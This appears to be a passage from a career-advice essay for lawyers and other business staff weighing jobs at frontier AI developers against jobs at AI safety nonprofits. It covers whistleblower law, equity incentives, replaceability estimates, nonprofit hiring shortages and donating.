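California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (National Law Review). They can report concerns to regulators or inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to do so, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Winshell (2025) criticizes the result in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

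The definition depends on responsibilities rather than job titles. An operations manager who runs the response to security incidents should qualify. A lawyer who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report also has a good argument for qualifying, although lawyers' confidentiality duties complicate anything they disclose. A salesperson, an accountant or a general recruiter almost certainly doesn't qualify, even if they see the same evidence.

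Older laws give those employees some protection. California forbids employers to punish any employee for reporting a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a supervisor. That should cover a salesperson who reports that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, which breaches SB 53. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, federal law also protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could help finance staff in particular.

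The gap is a danger that breaks no law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter in June 2024, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. SB 53 narrows the gap for risk staff only. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would narrow it for everyone:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
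| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees in the state | Suspected breaches of any law |
| Federal securities law | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet passed) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to deal with a specific danger to the public |

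The bill would protect people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they turned out to be wrong. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new session, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies.

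Even under a broad law, employees would struggle to prove retaliation, because a company rarely admits that it fired someone for speaking up and can usually point to some other reason. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove that OpenAI retaliated against the executive it fired in January. Employees have a better chance if they keep a dated record of what they reported and to whom, but they should ask an independent lawyer before copying any company documents.

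### Shares as a reason to stay

Developers pay staff partly in shares, which employees earn gradually, or "vest", by staying. Coxon said that at Anthropic none vest in the first six months. He left two months before any of his would have vested, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The value of what he gave up isn't public. He still owns part of OpenAI, so he would lose money if his warnings damaged the whole industry. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably had vested shares.

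Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million, which had already vested, when he refused to sign OpenAI's gag agreement.

Unvested shares make it expensive to leave. If an accountant receives shares worth $480,000 that vest evenly over four years, each month in the job adds $10,000 to their pay. If the share price triples, each month adds $30,000, so the accountant has the most to lose by leaving when the company is growing fastest.

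Vested shares don't have this effect, because the accountant can leave and keep them. They can still affect the accountant's opinions, though. With $480,000 in vested shares, the accountant would lose $120,000 if a safety pause cut the share price by a quarter. Selling the shares removes that conflict, and selling is becoming easier at Anthropic now that the public can buy them. Planning to give the money to charity doesn't remove the conflict, because the accountant would still want a high price and would have an unselfish reason to want it.

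Experiments suggest that even small sums can bias people who are trying to be accurate. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave students the same evidence from a real lawsuit over a traffic accident. Each student played one side, negotiated a settlement for real money, and privately predicted what the judge had awarded. They earned a small bonus if the prediction was close. When students knew their side before they read the evidence, those playing the plaintiff predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the defendant. When students learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 94% of pairs settled, compared with 72% in the first group.

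The students had very little at stake and about an hour to become biased, while an employee may have hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake and several years. The experiment wasn't about AI companies, and people who know about a conflict of interest may try to correct for it. But the experiment supports the easy precaution of studying the case for and against a company, and writing down a conclusion, before getting an offer from it.

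### How beliefs change on the job

A job can also change people's opinions when they own no shares in the company. In 1951 the psychologist Seymour Lieberman surveyed more than 2,000 workers at a unionised American factory. Over the next year or so, 23 of them became foremen and 35 became union stewards. When he surveyed them again, the foremen had become more favourable to management and the stewards to the union, compared with similar workers who had kept their old jobs. Eight of the foremen later returned to the factory floor, and their opinions mostly reverted.

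The groups were small, and Lieberman asked about attitudes to the company and the union rather than predictions about the world. Still, the study fits Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic. He says he saw how far his thinking had shifted only after he left. The study also suggests that a promotion could change people's views as much as time at the company does. For example, a lawyer who becomes head of the team that secures compute may start to see a delay as a failure.

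It is less clear that people at AI developers stop worrying about AI. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Balesni and Evan Hubinger both put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, while the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. People who post about extinction are not a random sample of staff, and many senior employees joined because they were already worried. But if these jobs reliably made people complacent, we wouldn't expect the most senior staff to be the most concerned.

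People may instead change their minds about what their company should do about the danger. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes became excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead. An employee could therefore become more afraid of AI each year and also more certain that their employer must build it first.

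Social pressure can affect which of these beliefs people say aloud. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, said staff had long avoided speaking publicly for fear of seeming alarmist. After Coxon resigned, many spoke up within a week. Their opinions can't have changed that fast, so fear of how others would react probably explains much of the earlier silence. A salesperson may feel more of this pressure than a safety researcher, because colleagues whose pay depends on the next deal have less reason to welcome doubts about it.

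However, staff who change their minds at work may have heard good arguments. They know things that outsiders don't, such as how well a safeguard works or how a rival behaved in private talks. Someone might join Anthropic believing that it should stop building frontier models, hear Holden Karnofsky explain why its competitors would be delighted if it did, and rightly change their mind. Getting a new opinion from a colleague isn't enough to make it corrupt. People who avoid working for developers also have friends and reputations that make some conclusions uncomfortable.

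A job can also change someone's mind in the other direction. Coxon called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, which also doesn't describe weighing evidence. His conclusion may still be right, because how a person came to a belief is a reason to check it but doesn't show that it is false.

Employees can check an argument by repeating it to informed people who have nothing to gain from it. An employee who now thinks Anthropic should train its next model quickly can ask whether the reason would persuade a worried friend at a university, or whether they would accept it from someone at OpenAI. This works badly when the argument depends on secret information. It then helps if the employee wrote down, before joining, what the company would have to do to make them leave. If the company later does it and they want to stay, they can compare their new reasons with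 what they wrote, and show both to someone who doesn't work there.

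## What one more employee adds, and where else that person could work

How much good or harm an employee does at a developer depends on who the company would have hired instead, and on the best job the employee could have taken elsewhere. Even if Anthropic would have sold nearly as much without a particular salesperson, their choice to work there could leave a short-staffed nonprofit without help it badly needs.

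### The runner-up

80,000 Hours doesn't find the replaceability argument very strong. This is the argument that taking a slightly harmful job at a famous AI company does no real harm, because one of the many other applicants would have done the same work. Companies choose imperfectly, but whoever gets the offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers are short of good people, so an extra candidate lets them get more done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight.

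The point about shortages is more convincing for researchers than for business staff, because few people can manage a huge training run, while San Francisco has many good accountants.

However, the runner-up for a job as Anthropic's compute lawyer may go to OpenAI instead, and OpenAI's second choice may go to a cloud company. The chain ends when somebody takes a job outside AI or an employer gives up on filling a post. When a lawyer leaves a bank for Anthropic, the AI industry can therefore gain most of an extra lawyer's work, even if Anthropic gets only a slightly better lawyer than it would have hired otherwise.

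80,000 Hours also argues on moral grounds that someone who believes a job is harmful has a strong common-sense case for refusing it, even if the work will get done either way. For example, most people would think badly of a press officer who knowingly wrote a misleading statement and then said a colleague would have written it otherwise.

An anonymous adviser consulted by 80,000 Hours defended taking such jobs by arguing that one more researcher adds little to the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so the adviser put one researcher's addition at about 1/6,000. The adviser thought someone worried about AI risk could easily outweigh that by learning from capabilities work and later leading a new area of safety research. This relied on a belief that speeding up AI at that time reduced safety only slightly, and the adviser said the argument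 didn't apply to large actors such as whole companies or funders. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this reasoning but is wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

Counting conference authors is a crude method. Most of these authors don't build frontier models, so a frontier researcher's share is probably larger than 1/6,000, while a payroll manager's is probably smaller. A small share doesn't mean nobody is responsible, since 6,000 people who each add 1/6,000 make up the whole field.

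### Nine minutes a year

A similar calculation can be made for business staff. These figures are only an illustration:

1. A developer has 5,000 employees, close to Anthropic's size, and each contributes equally. One hire adds 1/5,000, or 0.02%, to its output.
2. The runner-up would have done two-thirds as much, so the hire adds only a third of that, or 1/15,000.
3. The company supplies a quarter of all progress at the frontier, so the hire adds 1/60,000 to the total.

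A year has 525,600 minutes, so a year's work brings progress forward by about nine minutes.

Every one of these inputs could be badly wrong. Changing them gives:

| Change to the example | Effect of a year's work |
|---|---|
| None | 9 minutes |
| The company supplies half of frontier progress | 18 minutes |
| The post would otherwise have stayed empty | 26 minutes |
| The employee matters ten times as much as the average | 1 hour 28 minutes |
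| All three of these changes together | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| The employee matters a tenth as much as the average, and the runner-up would have done 90% as much | 16 seconds |

Revenue may be a more natural starting point for a salesperson. If one brings in $10 million a year that the runner-up for the job wouldn't have, that is about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. If progress rose in proportion to revenue, this would bring it forward by about 19 minutes. The true figure is probably lower, because doubling a company's compute doesn't double the speed of its research.

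A compute lawyer could have a much larger effect. Suppose a developer is about to add 5% to its compute, and a good lawyer closes the deal a week sooner than the runner-up for the job would have. On the same generous assumption, closing the deal that week sooner would bring progress forward by about two hours, as much as the average employee in the example does in 14 years.

On the same figures as before (2,000 people working on safety, at $1 million each per year), a nine-minute acceleration loses them about eight working days in total, worth roughly $33,000. Someone who worked on safety full-time would add far more than eight days, even after subtracting what the runner-up for that job would have done. So for an average employee, the work they could have done elsewhere matters more than the acceleration they cause. With all three increases in the table, however, the loss is two person-years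 of safety work for every year the employee works, which is more than an ordinary safety employee could make up.

The example also assumes that progress is smooth, so each bit of extra work makes AI arrive slightly sooner. But most sales probably change nothing, and a few might matter a lot, such as a deal that convinces investors to back a new kind of AI product. People usually can't tell in advance which deals will matter.

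### The benefits are small too

If a careful developer's success makes AI safer, the same division applies to that benefit. Suppose that a year of Anthropic's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, a remarkable achievement. A hire who adds 1/15,000 to that work lowers the chance by about one in 1.5 million.

Among eight billion people, this still amounts to saving more than 5,000 lives on average, so a tiny effect on the risk could be worth a career. But if Anthropic's work raises the risk by a percentage point, the same hire would cause that many deaths on average. An applicant who dismisses nine minutes as trivial can't also count the 5,000 lives as a reason to join. The small size of one person's share doesn't settle whether the company's growth is good or bad, which is still the main question for most business jobs.

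The division by 5,000 doesn't apply to someone who can change a safety decision, because a rule on when to report incidents, for example, covers the whole company whatever its size. Suppose a lawyer has a 1% chance each year of improving such a rule, and the next-best candidate would have had a 0.9% chance. The lawyer adds a 0.1% chance, which is 15 times their share of the company's output. The rule also has to be important, since a better reporting rule reduces the risk much less than the company's other work might raise it.

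For decisions that affect safety, the values of the person who would otherwise be hired may matter more than their skill. Two good lawyers would write much the same payment terms, but one who fears a catastrophe might insist on reporting a borderline incident that the other would let pass. A skilful lawyer can also do harm, for example by finding a way to make a safety promise meaningless.

### Where safety organisations are short of staff

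Many business staff could instead work for nonprofits that study AI risk, test models or train people for this work. These nonprofits are much smaller than the developers, and some can't find the managers they need in order to grow.

80,000 Hours reports on two surveys, its own and one by a grantmaker it doesn't name, in which organisations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. These included chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager.

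The 80,000 Hours survey is probably the one that Conor Barnes describes in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). He and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, heard from 38 people running leading organisations. The leaders found it hard to hire great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes gives no percentages, so it's unclear how many leaders mentioned each group. 80,000 Hours gives no sample size for the grantmaker's survey.

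Later evidence mostly supports this. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Todd said that many organisations named operations as a bottleneck, including management, accounting, human resources and finding offices. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, drew on about three years of posts about hiring and on interviews with five senior operations professionals. Zurek concluded that heads of operations and chiefs of staff were especially scarce, and that leaving such a role empty can stop an organisation from growing. But much of this evidence is unpublished, a few organisations supplied most of the rest, and Zurek had been in the field for only four months.

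Job adverts are consistent with this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* looked at three years of openings on the 80,000 Hours job board and found that the most sought-after combination for leadership posts was management skills plus skills in operations, strategy or policy. Research and technical skills were much less sought after. However, adverts show only which skills employers want, not how hard those skills are to find.

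Most of these sources also have a reason to stress the shortage. 80,000 Hours tries to persuade people to take such jobs. The funder Coefficient Giving called leadership capacity an increasingly important constraint in a job advert, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. A chief of staff who had worked there for a few weeks wrote that each new hire could make more difference than they had expected, and urged people to apply.

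Employers complain of a shortage even though some of their openings get hundreds of applications. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to jobs that recruit and train people for the field, says this is because very few applicants have what the employers want. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it looked for someone to help run the fellowship. 80,000 Hours says there is often a significant gap between the best candidate and the second best, and that some posts stay empty. If so, a strong candidate is much harder to replace at a nonprofit than at a developer.

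Most applicants lack "context", the field's word for knowing what its organisations are trying to do and why. In a February 2026 comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Barnes gave this as one reason why people with great credentials still get rejected. He also said that an organisation may need more people but not have enough managers to take them on. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as law and operations, called their move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. A safety organisation that is short of managers may therefore still turn down an experienced manager.

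Employers disagree about how to deal with this. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk, but didn't require years in the field. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would give up several years of management experience for a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Many organisations have promoted junior staff for this reason. The supply of junior staff may soon improve, since Kairos, which trains people for the field, has raised $50 million and started a programme for generalists.

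A good senior hire could add a lot. 80,000 Hours knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. If a strong head of operations got the 40 new people started three months sooner than the runner-up would have, the organisation would gain ten person-years of work. The field would gain less, because some of those people would leave other safety jobs.

### Openings for lawyers

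The shortage seems less severe for lawyers than for chiefs of staff. Zurek distinguishes "hard ops", such as law and finance, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes. Organisations can usually hire for hard ops from outside the field, but soft ops usually require context. A commercial lawyer can therefore enter the field more easily, but is also easier to replace because the nonprofit can choose from many others.

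Several nonprofits have been looking for a general counsel, an organisation's chief lawyer. METR, an evaluator, offers $328,000 to $402,000 for its first in-house lawyer, based in Berkeley (*General Counsel*). FAR.AI, a safety research institute, offers $250,000 to $350,000 for a lawyer to handle contracts, employment, data privacy, intellectual property and the institute's own governance (*General Counsel*). In July it also advertised the job as part-time (*Fractional General Counsel*, 2026), so it may not have enough legal work for a full-time lawyer.

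MATS, which trains safety researchers, was still accepting applications for a general counsel in September, according to its job listing, *General Counsel*. GovAI, a policy research centre in London, particularly needs expertise in US nonprofit law, according to its own *General Counsel* listing. It wants a lawyer who can explain how likely a legal risk is and how bad the consequences would be, and who will look for creative ways to achieve ambitious goals.

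Legal research pays less. The Institute for Law & AI's *(Senior) Research Scholar* gives a range of $100,000 to $175,000, and the institute has also offered $130,000 for a fellowship that prepares people to become law professors. For comparison, METR's *Head of People* once offered $275,000 to $315,000 for someone to run human resources. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours was offering £93,000 to £130,000 for jobs on its headhunting team in London.

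BlueDot Impact says safety organisations' salaries can't compete with those of big technology companies. METR's offer suggests some come fairly close on salary, but a nonprofit can't offer shares. If a developer offered a lawyer the same salary as METR plus shares worth $480,000 over four years, choosing METR would cost the lawyer $120,000 a year, or more if the share price rose. 80,000 Hours' advisers sometimes suggest an "impact sabbatical", meaning a few years at lower pay before returning to the private sector. That may suit a lawyer better than a researcher, because law firms will still need contract lawyers when the sabbatical ends.

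Lawyers can also influence developers without joining one or working for a safety nonprofit. *What lawyers can do for AI safety* suggests work on standards for AI systems and on liability and insurance, which could change how much carelessness costs a company. Lawyers could also work in government. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so a lawyer in that office could affect how every large developer in the state interprets the law, whereas a compliance lawyer at OpenAI mostly affects OpenAI. 80,000 Hours says government bodies are at a disadvantage in recruiting because they can't match the companies' pay, which suggests that a good applicant there would be hard to replace.

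### Learning first and helping later

Some people join a developer mainly for career capital, which 80,000 Hours thinks can be a good reason early in a career. Staff see how the technology and the industry work, and get to know many of the people who will shape both. A nonprofit job may impress employers outside the field much less than one at a developer.

The case is weaker for experienced people. A lawyer who has negotiated contracts for twelve years doesn't need OpenAI to teach them how. They may lack context, but they can get that elsewhere. Several leaders in the 2025 survey thought that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a course or fellowship before starting a non-technical job. BlueDot Impact's course takes 30 hours and is free. (BlueDot Impact naturally recommends its own course, but it costs much less time to try than a job does.)

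Learning first also takes a long time to become worthwhile. Suppose someone spends three years at a developer, doing neither good nor harm, and is then 25% more useful in safety work than if they had gone straight into it. They need twelve years of safety work to make up for those three, so if they start at the developer in 2027, they catch up in 2042. That might be fine for a 25-year-old who expects slow progress, but it makes little sense for someone who thinks AI systems will take over AI research by 2029. Someone whom no safety organisation would hire today has much less to lose by waiting.

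A job at a developer can also close off some later jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a former employee's independence, especially if the person still owns shares. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer also generally can't act against a former client in the same or a closely related matter unless that client agrees. Someone who had negotiated METR's access to Anthropic's models on Anthropic's behalf might be unable to represent METR in a later negotiation. A lawyer who plans to learn at a developer and then help people hold it to account has reason to check this rule before accepting the job.

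### Giving the money away

A well-paid employee can also donate to safety organisations. Replaceability strengthens this argument for taking the job, because the runner-up would probably have spent the money on themselves. In the nine-minute example, people working on safety lose about $33,000 worth of work a year because of an average employee. An employee who donates $50,000 a year would seem to more than make up for that loss.

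That is true only if safety organisations can turn the money into more work, and many of them need staff more than money. According to Qureshi's summary of the May interview, METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, completing them all would take roughly four to eight years. A donation would speed this up only if METR could find more people to hire.

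Large donors are having trouble giving their money away, too. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main donor alone, according to its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A $50,000 gift would add 0.005% to that. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world choose which AI safety projects to fund. Zurek also warned in the spring that a share sale by Anthropic would probably bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage. Anthropic has since held the sale, so good managers may soon be much scarcer than donations from its staff.

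Small donors still have some advantages. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of philanthropic money in AI safety, and says there are whole groups of projects it doesn't fund. An employee who knows one of those projects well can support it without waiting for a busy grantmaker. Donations can also ease the staff shortage if organisations use them to raise pay. If a nonprofit's preferred candidate for chief operating officer is about to decline over a $100,000 gap in annual pay, a donor who covers the difference might do more good than one who funds another research fellowship.

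Donating shares is riskier than donating salary. Someone who promises to give away shares worth $480,000 will give $1.44 million if the price triples, but only $120,000 if it falls by three-quarters. The donor would have the most to give when AI companies are growing fastest, which may also be when safety work is most urgent. But the donor would have to wait years for all the shares to vest, so a gift made in 2030 would come too late to pay for safety work in 2027.

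A partner at a large law firm can donate as much as someone at a frontier developer, without helping to build AI. So donating is a good use of money that someone already earns at a developer, but a weak reason to take a job there. Earning money to donate probably makes the most sense for people whom safety organisations don't need. A chief of staff whom three nonprofits want to hire can almost certainly do more good by joining one of them.

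### A lawyer with three offers

Suppose a lawyer has negotiated software contracts for twelve years and now wants to reduce AI risk. A developer has offered her a choice between negotiating sales contracts and handling compliance with AI safety laws. A nonprofit that tests AI models wants her as its first general counsel. She isn't sure whether the developer is careful enough for its growth to be a good thing.

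In the sales job, she would mostly help deals close sooner, and the runner-up would probably do this nearly as well. She could affect safety through the contract terms that let the company monitor customers and cut them off. She should ask:

- Who can approve an exception to the monitoring terms, and how often did they do so last year?
- When did the company last turn down a large customer because of likely misuse, and who made that decision?
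- Does her bonus depend on how many contracts she closes?

A manager who describes a particular customer and what happened, without naming the customer, gives a job candidate some evidence, while one who only says that the company takes misuse seriously gives almost none. The candidate should also talk to someone who has left the team.

80,000 Hours guesses that criticism carries much more weight when it comes from a high performer, and advises employees to spend almost all their time doing their job well. This advice is awkward for sales staff, who would gain the standing to object to a dangerous contract by quickly closing many ordinary ones.

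In the compliance job, she could reduce the risk directly by doing her work well. She would help decide which incidents to report to regulators and how firmly to word the company's safety framework. Suppose 20 borderline incidents come up in a year, she judges two of them differently than the runner-up for the job would have, and executives follow her advice on one. She would then change one reporting decision a year, which might be the one that alerts a regulator to a serious problem. If executives decide before asking her, she would change nothing and might only help them defend their decisions.

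She should ask whether she could take a disagreement to the board without her manager's permission, and what the legal department changed in the last version of the safety framework. She can partly check the second answer by comparing the last two published versions and marking every place where "will" became "may" or a number disappeared. Outside evaluators may be able to tell her whether the company's lawyers usually help them get information or keep it from them.

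A general counsel at a nonprofit that evaluates AI developers would handle employment, data and ordinary contracts, and might also negotiate with developers over what the nonprofit can see and publish. When METR studied Anthropic's research, for example, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. A good general counsel might get the company to explain each removal, or get a neutral expert to rule on disputed ones. The developer could refuse, so success would depend on how much it wanted the evaluation.

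She should ask the nonprofit what it has put off for lack of a lawyer, and how much time its leaders spent on legal work last month. If an outside firm already does most of the work well, she might do nearly as much good part-time. She should also ask how long its money will last and how close the second-choice candidate was, though the nonprofit may not answer the last question.

If the nonprofit has a backlog and no other candidate nearly as good, its job is probably the best of the three. If it has another good candidate and the compliance job comes with real authority, she would probably do more good in compliance. The sales job comes last unless she finds strong evidence that the developer's growth makes AI safer. Even then, the runner-up for the sales job would produce most of that growth without her.

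Before accepting any of them, she should write down what would make her leave. For example:

| Job | When to check | Reasons to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Sales contracts | Every six months | The company signs a major customer after she has warned in writing of likely misuse, or drops the safety promise that persuaded her to trust it |
| Safety compliance | After each new version of the safety framework, and at least once a year | Executives twice overrule her on reporting a serious incident, or loosen a limit because a model has reached it |
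| Nonprofit general counsel | After the first year | An outside firm could do most of her work, or the nonprofit hides an important finding to keep a developer's cooperation |

"The company stops caring about safety" would be a bad condition for resigning, because an employee could always find some sign that it still cared. A deleted promise or a signed contract would be much harder to explain away. Her conditions should be serious enough that she wouldn't resign over an ordinary disagreement. She should usually object inside the company first, as her professional duties may require.

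Confidentiality makes these conditions harder for a lawyer to enforce. She can't tell a friend that executives hid an incident, so the friend can't hold her to her promise to leave. At least one condition should therefore depend on public facts, such as whether the company has changed its safety framework or lost its outside evaluators. For the others, she can get confidential advice from her own lawyer about her professional duties.

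Leaving the developer will also be easier if she has somewhere to go. If she takes the developer's job, she could ask the nonprofit whether she could get in touch again in a year, and offer to recommend another lawyer for its job.
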